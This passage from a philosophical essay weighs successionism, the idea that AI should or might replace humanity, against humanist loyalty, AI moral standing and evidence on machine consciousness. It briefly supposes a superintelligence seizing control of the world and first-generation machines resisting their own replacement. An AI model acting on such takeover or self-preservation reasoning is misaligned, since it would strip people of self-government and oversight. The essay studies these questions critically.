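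The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Williams's aliens arrive whether we like it or not. People who resist them might have to risk their lives, but people loyal to humanity today could avoid a confrontation by not building superintelligence.

### Singer and Savulescu reply

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's reply to Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the case, he says, we should reject the tribal instinct to side with our own.

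This answer is brave and consistent, but it gives successionists less support than they might hope. Even if a machine were wiser and happier than any human, it would not follow that removing us was the only way to prevent something terrible.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams at greater length in a 2009 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?". He argues that species is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on which creatures can interbreed. He also thinks the contrast with racism is an accident of history, because racists could have treated race as a basic reason without offering excuses.

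Savulescu tests whether species matters to us by imagining we discover that half the people on Earth are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much. Grau replies that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human in this sense. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

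Grau's reply successfully defends loyalty to humans but leaves it less clear who is human. If silicon neighbours belong because they have grown up among us and lived as we do, belonging doesn't depend on chromosomes. An AI that had lived such a life might belong too, although today's systems haven't lived anything like it.

Savulescu also considers a version of the burning building case in which the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. He expects us to feel much less pressure to rescue them, which suggests that we care about persons and not about humans as such. Grau answers that many of our customs show respect for humanity itself. For example, we don't eat our dead, though they are no longer conscious either. Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible, since being human may count for something even if being able to think and feel may count for much more.

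They also disagree about impartiality. Some utilitarians recommend judging from the standpoint of an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that a fair observer would also feel the world's joys. Grau doubts the joys would be much consolation. A superintelligence might not react as a human would, so this disagreement about human psychology doesn't settle whether a machine could judge impartially.

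Savulescu says people could resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality required them to give in, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right. Savulescu also writes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

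Savulescu's most useful question for the debate about AI is whether enhanced beings could use the same appeal to loyalty to favour their own kind over us. If humans may favour humans, it seems that superintelligent machines may favour machines. A humanist can accept this because loyalty has limits. Your neighbour may care more about her children than about yours, but she may not take your house and give it to them. Two groups loyal to their own kind can live in peace if both respect such limits. But a superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore them, which gives a humanist another reason not to build one.

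### People who might have been persons

Kagan thinks most of us aren't really speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of a lecture he gave, recounts his example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody thinks matters less. Kagan concludes that we give special weight to persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

Some humans aren't persons in this sense, because of profound brain damage. Most people still think these humans count for more than an animal with similar mental abilities. Kagan tentatively explains this by saying that they could have been persons. He calls them "modal persons", because philosophers use "modality" for what could or must be the case.

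| Being | Is it a person? | Could it have been one? | Weight on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult human | Yes | – | That of a person |
| Human with profound brain damage since infancy | No | Yes | More than an animal with similar abilities |
| Ordinary dog | No | No, with today's technology | Some, but less |
| Conscious, self-aware superintelligence | Yes | – | That of a person |
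| Simple AI system that can feel pain | No | Perhaps, with different training | Unclear |

Kagan's view doesn't support the humanist in favoring humans over a conscious, self-aware superintelligence. Such a superintelligence would be a person, so its interests would have the same special weight as ours.

Simpler AI systems raise a problem that Kagan's critics had already found with dogs. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, imagines inserting genes that would gradually make a dog's brain grow until the dog became a person. DeGrazia points out that once this treatment existed, every normal dog would be a being that might have been a person. On Kagan's view, dogs would then count for more than before, although nothing about them had changed.

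AI would make this problem worse. A small network might have become a self-aware mind if its engineers had trained it for longer or on different data. If it could feel pain, its pain might count for more than an equal pain in a mouse simply because it could have been trained differently, which is hard to believe. DeGrazia compares the appeal to what might have been with a missed kick in American football. Fans may regret that the kicker could have scored, but the team still gets no points.

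Kagan could answer that different training would have produced a different individual. DeGrazia argues that the enhanced dog would still be the same animal, because the same life and capacity for consciousness would continue. It is less clear that an AI system trained differently would be the same individual, since engineers can overwrite almost everything in it. McMahan holds that something without the capacity for consciousness can't become a person and remain the same individual. If he is right, a network that had never had this capacity would not be a modal person, whatever engineers might have turned it into.

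Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), describes Kagan's proposal as giving more weight to members of a species whose typical adults are persons. He agrees that this isn't speciesism, but points out that defenders of natural law ethics have long held the same view and that it has attracted much criticism. Singer thinks that whether it is wrong to kill a being depends on its actual characteristics, not its species. This has led him to conclusions about severely disabled infants that many people find appalling. But he and Kagan largely agree about a self-aware superintelligence, since neither would give its interests less weight for not being human.

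### My family and other llamas

In her essay "Why I am not a successionist", the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She doesn't try to show that humans have some special quality, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with "smarter, kinder, happier people". She could understand someone who took comfort in the survival of other minds if human extinction were certain, but she can't accept choosing extinction for the sake of those minds.

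Panickssery would accept change if it were very gradual improvement, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, much as our ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

The llama story is a good test of the reply that superintelligence would be humanity's own achievement. The chimpanzees raised the llamas, so they could claim some credit for what the llamas became. But it would be odd to tell the last chimpanzee that the llamas' future was still a chimpanzee future.

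Panickssery says that her preference is hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that being born with a preference doesn't justify it. But Panickssery also says that people can agree to let one another prefer their own families. Nobody could make a similar agreement about hurting opponents, because each person would want to be spared the other's attacks.

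Her comparison with the family proves less than it seems to. It would be wrong to kill or sterilise a family of strangers to replace them with better people, and you don't have to be loyal to them to see this. The llamas also wrong the chimpanzees if they operate without consent. Loyalty makes more difference in Future B, where people freely choose to have no children. Someone who cared only about the amount of good in the world would regret nothing if the machines' lives were at least as good as ours, but Panickssery would still regret that there were no more people.

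The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude towards valuable things in general. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, give the example of the Great Pyramid, which we could have good reason not to knock down even if we could build a finer one on the same spot. A family might keep a shabby dining table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen thought that human beings have a value worth preserving, and that the fact "that they are us" gives us an additional reason to preserve them. He allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh such reasons. These are still good reasons to want humanity to continue, though they wouldn't justify forcing anyone to have children.

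### Where partiality has to stop

Suppose your brother and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either him or the two strangers. Pugh and colleagues think you may save your brother. But they think that if the one person were instead a stranger of your own race, your shared race would not justify letting the other two drown. A humanist who defends loyalty to our species has to show that it is like favoring a brother rather than favoring one's own race.

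The philosopher John Cottingham suggests that partiality is justified if it belongs in any plausible picture of a flourishing human life. This test would justify favoring one's family but not racism, because societies do better without racism. Pugh and colleagues find the test too weak, since it seems to imply that racism would be acceptable if it made people flourish. They suggest that loyalty to humans could rest on a shared history, in which humans, and only humans, together developed the abilities that make us persons.

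They test the idea by imagining a fire in which you can save either a human or a benevolent alien who is a person. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think you must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it at least plausible that you may save the human. But they think the idea gives only a weak reason to favor humans, which applies after we have met our duties to persons of every kind. They quote McMahan's view that even if species membership mattered, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. They also doubt whether the idea can be fully defended.

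Shared history can't be the whole answer, because a racial group may have a long shared history too. We also have to ask what people do to outsiders in the name of loyalty. A father may give his daughter more of what is his, but not what he owes to others. He may pay for her piano lessons and not for anyone else's, but he may not steal another child's piano for her or, if he is a judge, acquit her of a crime.

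Shared history could also give a woman more reason to help a conscious AI friend of ten years than to help a human stranger. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a formula for concern of this kind:

*S* = sum of *c* × *w*

Here *w* is how well each being is doing and *c* is how closely that being is connected to you. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every being that can feel. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between. He measures connection by shared information, giving less credit for information that many others also have. If only the woman and her AI remember a conversation, each gets half the credit for it, but if eight billion people share something, each gets an eight-billionth. By this measure, ten years of private conversation would count for a great deal, and merely being human for almost nothing. That may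 be a reason to doubt the formula, since we would go to a burning building to rescue someone just because they are human.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) propose in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* that moral standing itself depends on relations, not on properties such as sentience. On this view, the AI friend might matter morally even if nobody could establish that it felt anything. But a man whom everyone shuns has hardly any relationships, and it would still be wrong to torture him. So the woman's relationship with her AI friend better explains what she owes it than why nobody should be cruel to it.

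A woman could have so many implants and genetic changes that she thought a thousand times faster than her brothers and could never have children with an ordinary man. Biologists might no longer count her as a member of our species, but her brothers would still regard her as their sister. Loyalty to humans can include her, because it need not depend on biology. But if she took control of the world, a humanist would object just as strongly as if a machine had done it. The objection is to losing self-government, whatever the ruler is made of, so it doesn't depend on speciesism.

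Loyalty to humans is hardest to defend when many machines are at stake. Suppose a fire threatens one human and many conscious AI systems, each with an interest in survival equal to a person's and none with a backup. If loyalty lets you count the human as *k* machines, you should save the human only when there are fewer than *k* machines. If loyalty merely breaks ties, *k* is barely more than 1, and you should save two machines over the human. To prefer the human to a million machines, you would need a *k* above a million, which comes close to saying that the machines don't matter.

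*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* finds this kind of difficulty in three recent books on which beings deserve moral concern. Taken at face value, their principles could make humanity a much lower priority, although the books recommend fairly cautious steps. AI makes the problem more pressing because software is easy to copy. Hendrycks argues that identical copies shouldn't each count as a separate loss, just as shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would leave the play intact. But he also thinks copies become distinct as they gather different memories, so a million working copies could soon each have a separate claim to moral concern.

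It also matters which side has more power. Williams noticed that people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and sympathise with it in subordinate ones. Humans would be weaker than a superintelligence, but they are dominant over today's AI systems. If any of those systems are conscious, people who appeal to loyalty to justify keeping them as property sound more like slaveholders than like a minority defending its culture.

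Voting would put the humanist in the most awkward position. If conscious AI persons lived among us and asked for the vote, she might refuse in order to preserve human self-government. White South Africans defended apartheid on similar grounds while denying most of the country's people the vote. But if the AI persons could vote, a company could make a hundred million copies of them before an election, and humans could lose their self-government without anyone breaking the law.

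## The claim that better beings should replace humanity, and the charge of prejudice against humans

The value claim holds that machines would be better than humans, or live better lives, and should inherit the future for that reason. This goes further than counting their interests equally with ours, which could itself let them outvote us by copying themselves. Faggella's "worthy successor" is a popular version of the idea. The philosopher Derek Shiller has given the most careful academic version in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which argues that once we can create artificial beings with significantly better lives than ours, we should let our species die out and leave the planet's resources to them.

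### Shiller's argument

Shiller's conclusion follows from four premises:

1. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings who live much better lives than humans do.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support more well-being if they went to these beings instead of to humans.
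4. Making way for them would cost us comparatively little.

Shiller derives premise 1 from a principle few people reject, that we shouldn't make small gains for ourselves when the harm to future generations would be far greater. Suppose we burn coal today and people in 2200 suffer for it. A different energy policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would have been alive in 2200. The people who suffer from our coal would never have existed without it, so we haven't made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If burning the coal was still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with worse lives over one with better lives. He thinks we would be doing the same thing if we chose a human future over a better artificial one.

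For premise 2, he assumes engineers will be able to reproduce whatever nature does with neurons, including consciousness, love and a taste for mathematics. He also assumes they can leave out our defects. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

Under Shiller's proposal, people would have fewer children, or none, and nobody would force them out or kill them. The last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He says replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he doesn't say that couples who go on having children do wrong. He therefore recommends something like Future B.

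Some people would say that our imperfections give life its depth. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be empty, but he doubts that evolution happened to give us the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will later appreciate being solvent. If a good life needs failure, or even death, engineers could build in the right amount. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects that making good new minds will be easier than fixing human bodies, and points out that even a perfected human would need food and living space.

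He also considers the worry that the world would be less varied without us. He replies that machines could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small communities of humans could remain to preserve diversity. This is a large concession, because it turns an argument for extinction into one for a smaller human population.

### More well-being from the same energy

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020, published as a book chapter in 2021) gives detailed reasons to believe premises 2 and 3. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974, which he called a "utility monster", to embarrass utilitarians, who would apparently have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

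Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They don't need housing or food, and their pleasures might never grow dull. Their pleasures might also be stronger than ours. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance in digital minds.

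Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy can then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. Suppose also that a digital life is twice as good as a human one, and that there is exactly enough energy for eight billion people.

| Who gets the energy | Humans | Digital minds | Total well-being (in human lives) |
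|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| Half each | 4 billion | 480 billion | 964 billion |
| Digital minds only | 0 | 960 billion | 1,920 billion |

Most of the gain comes from digital lives needing fewer resources, not from their quality. Even if they were no better than ours, the last row would still be 120 times the first. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate an individual who gets more out of resources than a human can with a crowd that does so by being numerous. The difference matters to the value claim, because needing fewer resources doesn't make anyone a better being. If it did, people who eat little would have a claim to replace people who eat a lot.

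Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend replacing humanity. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find the split more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, humanity's 0.01 per cent would be worth as much as the whole world economy is now.

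This casts doubt on premise 3. Resources are finite, but in the rich future that Shiller hopes for, humans could live very well on a small share of them. A strict utilitarian would still object to giving us that share, since it could support many digital lives. Shiller can't easily make that objection after agreeing that some humans might stay.

Making the split last would be harder. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds could copy themselves at will, the payment would fall until it could support a digital mind but not a human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and argue that we would accept similar limits on ourselves if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom they cite, would avoid the problem by not creating such beings, so that nobody would have to refuse help to a starving digital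 mind.

### Choosing who will exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, "not making happy people". If he is right, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. They think it more plausible to give existing people some extra weight.

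Shiller can avoid part of this dispute by arguing that somebody will be alive in 2200 whatever we do, and that it should be whoever would live best. He doesn't have to claim that we should fill the world with as many happy beings as possible.

But the coal example doesn't support such a demanding standard. One can condemn people who leave their successors with bad lives without holding that everyone must produce the best lives possible. A couple who know that waiting a month to conceive would spare their child constant pain should wait, but hardly anyone thinks they should give up having their own child because a stranger's embryo would probably grow into a happier person.

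Shiller replies to such views that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if only harms counted. That is a good reason to count benefits too, but not to count them as heavily as harms. If a pill that cost a penny would double the happiness of everyone born after 2100, we should surely pay the penny. Premise 1 is therefore plausible when the change requires only a small sacrifice and there is no other reason against it. Whether there is another reason against replacing humanity depends on what we would lose.

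### Reasons not to swap

Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things, such as the Great Pyramid, applies directly to Shiller's proposal. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) bases this bias partly on the idea that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. On Shiller's approach, by contrast, humans are like glasses of well-being, which we should pour into larger glasses when we can.

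Ralf Bader's review of the book that contains Cohen's essay puts the bias as a formula. As Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, explains, we should replace an existing thing *x* with a better thing *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for being the thing that already exists. If *x* is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, we should refuse to swap it for something worth 115 but accept something worth 125. So Cohen's bias protects humanity from slightly better successors but not necessarily from vastly better ones, and Shiller promises lives that are close to ideal. A humanist would have to give humanity a very large extra weight, and Cohen's theory doesn't say how large it should be.

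Bader also objects that if we did swap *x* for the thing worth 115, the new thing would then exist and get extra weight of its own, so we would have good reason to dread the swap beforehand and to be glad of it afterwards. He thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra weight. This seems right about people at least, since the size of the gain in health isn't why a hospital refuses to exchange its patients for healthier ones.

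Cohen's argument would also no longer apply if succession were inevitable, as Sutton believes it is. Cohen counts a future thing as existing if it will exist whatever we do. Bader points out that when a replacement is certain, the bias applies equally to the old thing and its replacement, and so gives no reason for regret.

Others have tried to explain Cohen's examples without his theory. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want the best outcome can explain many of the examples by counting historical significance as a kind of value. A finer pyramid built tomorrow would not be 4,500 years old, and no machine could belong to the species that invented writing. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) appeals instead to the pain of severing our attachments to things that are part of our lives. That pain gives us a strong reason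 to keep humanity going now, when billions of people are attached to it, but the reason would weaken if people stopped caring about humanity.

### Projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks our attachment to humanity's future goes deeper than most of us realise. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks you to imagine that you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. A cancer researcher whose work needs another fifty years might see little point in continuing, and Scheffler suspects that many other activities would lose their appeal too.

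His later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care about the people who come after us. The review *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters, 2020) describes them. Humanity's survival is in our interest because many of our projects need a future. We also love humanity for its own sake. We value songs, friendships and traditions that would vanish with us, and valuing something involves wanting it to last. Finally, we depend on future people as they depend on us, because our lives would go worse if we knew they would never exist.

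Scheffler's reasons count against premise 4. If humanity's end would make much of what people do pointless, then dying out harms the last generations, even if nobody dies early and everybody has good company.

Meijers and Wolters doubt that these reasons carry much weight by themselves. Rich people may have self-interested reasons to end world poverty, but those are trivial compared with how terrible poverty is for the poor. Shiller could say that our wish to see our projects continue is equally trivial compared with the happiness of billions of artificial beings. But Meijers and Wolters also suggest that justice may require us to protect one another's chance of a worthwhile life. If so, people alive now might owe it to one another to keep humanity going.

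A successionist can also accept everything Scheffler says about projects and argue that machines could carry those projects on. Scheffler writes that we want the "chain of generations" to continue, and Crocker (2021) argues that his reasons would still apply if our successors came into existence in some unfamiliar way. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher uses the idea of a "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that continue after our own, as a reason to create such offspring, who he thinks could make our lives more meaningful.

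The idea that machines could carry on human projects works better for some projects than for others. A mathematician might be delighted that machines would finish her proof. But a cancer researcher wants to cure people, and machines couldn't do that if there were no people left. If a grandmother hopes her family will go on making her dumplings at New Year, preserving the recipe wouldn't fulfill that hope.

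### A voluntary ending

Neither Cohen nor Scheffler shows that a slow, voluntary Future B would be wrong. A large enough gain can outweigh the bias Cohen defends, and Scheffler describes what matters to people who are attached to humanity's future. If everyone had lost that attachment and freely chose not to have children, nobody would have a complaint. Their arguments still explain why people today can regret the prospect, and why a government shouldn't try to bring it about by persuading people that humanity has had its turn.

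Extinction by consent is also much less likely than Shiller's proposal suggests, because it needs almost everyone to agree for generations. Suppose 99 per cent of people stopped having children, and the other 1 per cent, about 80 million people, had three children per couple. If their descendants did the same, more than ten billion people would be alive twelve generations later. Extinction would then require pressuring the families who wanted to keep having children, which Shiller rules out. Without pressure, the most likely result is a smaller human population living beside the machines.

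### Prejudice against humans

Shiller expects readers to resist his conclusion, and attributes their reluctance to the kind of attachment that also leads people to favour their own sex or race. His critics say that ranking beings by their abilities and letting the higher ones displace the lower is itself a prejudice against humans.

One critic has called the successionist outlook "cosmo-eugenicist". Suppose a man wants to replace your forest with plastic plants because they would be greener, smell stronger and house more birdsong. Whatever quality you say you like in real trees, he offers more of it. You don't have to win this argument to keep your forest. In the same way, the critic says, people may defend themselves and their children without first proving that they are the best possible use of their atoms.

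The forest story is a good warning against reducing everything we love to a list of measurable qualities. But the man in the story has an easy task only because plastic plants are worse. Many people would welcome a forest with taller trees, more animals and no mosquitoes. And if people may pursue their goals without justifying them, so may an engineer who wants to build our replacement, and so may the replacement. The right to defend yourself needs the same limits as loyalty to your own kind, since it doesn't entitle anyone to take what belongs to others.

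Torres's label "pro-extinctionism" fits Shiller, who says openly that we should "engineer" our extinction. Torres also compares autonomous superintelligences with an invasive species released on an island. That comparison doesn't fit Shiller's proposal, because the artificial beings would replace us only after people had stopped having children.

The word "eugenics" also has some basis in Shiller's text. He borrows from Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life, and extends it from choosing between embryos to choosing between humans and machines. The history of eugenics is a reason to distrust anyone who offers to decide which kinds of people should have descendants. But most eugenic programmes used force, which Shiller rejects, so the comparison justifies suspicion without refuting his argument.

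A successionist can answer that he values a capacity and doesn't favour a group. A patient who chooses the more skilful of two surgeons isn't prejudiced against the other. Similarly, the successionist may say that he would give the future to whoever could live best, and that he would choose humans if they could live better than their proposed successors.

This is a fair answer if he has a good reason for choosing the capacity and applies it to everyone. Officials in the American South used to make people pass literacy tests before they could vote. Reading is a real ability with some connection to voting, but the officials chose the tests because they would exclude Black citizens, and they gave white applicants easier questions or exempted them. If someone picks a capacity because he already knows who has it, valuing the capacity is another way of favouring the group.

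One way to test whether a successionist is doing this is to ask what he would say if his standard favored somebody else. If he ranks beings by intelligence, he should explain why clever people are not entitled to displace less clever ones. If he ranks them by well-being per unit of energy, he may have to prefer insects. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind requires, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being. They also describe a mind that only wants someone to press a red button once. Few people would leave the Earth to such a mind, even though it would be very easy to satisfy.

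Most successionists would reject the insects for not being clever enough and the button-lover for having too limited a life. They may be right, but they are combining several standards, and they need a reason for that combination other than that it suits the machines they have in mind. A humanist might add kindness to strangers or a sense of humour to those standards.

Shiller does better than most here, because his list of good qualities includes care, loyalty and wisdom, which hardly anyone would call machine virtues. But he also counts it in the machines' favour that they could live without organic food. That is a fact about the resources they need, and we don't normally think that people who need fewer resources have a better claim to the future than, say, people who need dialysis.

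### Who replaces the replacements

If better beings should inherit the world, the machines that replaced us would in turn have to make way for still better ones, and so on. Shulman and Bostrom describe how fast this might happen. A human couple needs nine months to produce a baby, but a company could delete an "obsolete" digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Economic pressure might make such deletions very frequent.

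Shiller wouldn't approve of the deletions, since he wants each generation to live out its life. He could also say that the sequence would end once engineers had designed the best possible life. But there may be no best possible life. Shulman and Bostrom see no reason why human size should be the best size for a mind, and if larger minds always got more out of the available energy, there would always be a better design to wait for.

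An endless sequence of replacements need not be absurd if every generation lives well and nobody dies early, since human generations already succeed one another in this way. But the successionist faces a difficulty if the first machines object to being replaced. They might say that they have lives, projects and a history of their own, and would like to have descendants of their own kind even if a better kind is available. If that is a good reason for them to stay, it is a good reason for us to stay now. If it isn't, the machines that replace us should also give way to better successors.

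Cohen's bias would let the machines refuse to be replaced. In the earlier example, suppose we had mistakenly replaced humanity, worth 100, with machines worth 115, when we should have waited for something worth more than 120. If the machines' extra weight was 23, they should not give way to anything worth less than 138. Anyone who accepts Cohen's view should therefore be very careful about the first successor, because it could rightly stay even if waiting would have produced something better.

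### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

All these comparisons assume that the machines would feel something. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If our successors were not conscious, replacing us would destroy nearly all the value it was supposed to increase.

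Researchers have looked for consciousness in AI systems mainly in two ways, by examining how the systems work and by asking the systems themselves. In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues listed features drawn from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked which ones AI systems had. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so they looked for similar broadcasting in software. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. They published an updated account of the method in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025.

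The method's reliability depends on the theories it uses. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* on a test of global workspace theory and its rival, integrated information theory. Supporters of both had agreed beforehand on what each predicted, and the researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts the approach for a different reason. He argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case no program would be conscious however it was organised.

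In January 2026 Shiller and his colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the first results of their Digital Consciousness Model, which combines many competing theories of consciousness to estimate the probability that a system is conscious. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger.

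Asking the systems is less reliable, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Cameron Berg and his colleagues tried to get around this in 2025. When they prompted models to attend to their own processing, the models often reported experiences. When they suppressed internal features associated with deception in one model, such reports became more common, which one would not expect if the model were just playing a part. But a model could repeat what it had learned from people without deception and still feel nothing.

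Lindsey tested whether such reports could be accurate. In an October 2025 experiment, he inserted the pattern for a concept into Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, so it had some access to its own states, but that access was unreliable. Lindsey did not conclude that Claude was conscious. A system can report on its internal state without being conscious, as a car's dashboard does.

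AI systems have become far more capable since these studies, but capability alone is little evidence of feeling. Future engineers might also try to build conscious machines, which would be better candidates than today's. For now, nobody can tell whether a given system is conscious.

Someone who judges only by expected value might still favour replacement. In the table above, the all-digital world contains 1,920 billion units of well-being. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that the digital minds were conscious, its expected value would be 19.2 billion, more than twice that of the human world. But there would be a 99 per cent chance that nobody on the planet felt anything and that nobody was left to correct the mistake. Most people would refuse that bet, and they could avoid it by keeping humans alive beside the machines while researchers learned more about whether the machines were conscious.

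### Artificial heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* began a 2024 exchange in *Philosophy & Technology* about whether unconscious successors might still be better than none. Lavazza and Vilaça think humanity has intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent its extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they think we should build humanoid robots to preserve some of that value.

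Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can learn to imitate her dying daughter. They imagine robots that learn the memories, manners and tastes of particular people. They doubt these robots would be conscious, but argue that the machines would still have some value. The robots might behave generously, and might one day restart life from chemicals and help it evolve towards beings like us. Because people would disagree about which human traits to pass on, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning system help choose.

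*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, objects that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. It also questions how much the robots' achievements would be worth. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel in our sleep, and fewer still if nobody would ever be awake to read it. The commentary grants that planning for the worst is reasonable, but concludes that the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

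The sleepwalker example is convincing, so Lavazza and Vilaça's case rests mainly on the hope that the robots would bring back conscious life. That could be very valuable, but the robots would then be acting more as caretakers than as heirs.

Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether successors with no freedom to go wrong would be superior to fallible humans. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots would have some freedom and would face an unpredictable environment, so they could go wrong too. They add that the robots would begin without some of our selfishness and aggression, but might not build a better society. They also agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee better successors, because it would work from human ideas of what is good.

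Torres has criticised the project as "digital eugenics", since somebody would have to decide which people and traits deserved copying. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects more generally to Torres's reasoning about extinction. The worry about selection is serious, and Lavazza and Vilaça themselves ask whether the robots should copy only young people or leave out criminals.

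Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal is nevertheless much easier for a humanist to accept than Shiller's. Shiller would have humans make way for better beings even when humanity could go on living. Lavazza and Vilaça would have robots succeed us only when nothing could save us, so the robots would displace nobody. A humanist could support that plan as a precaution while still wanting humanity to survive.
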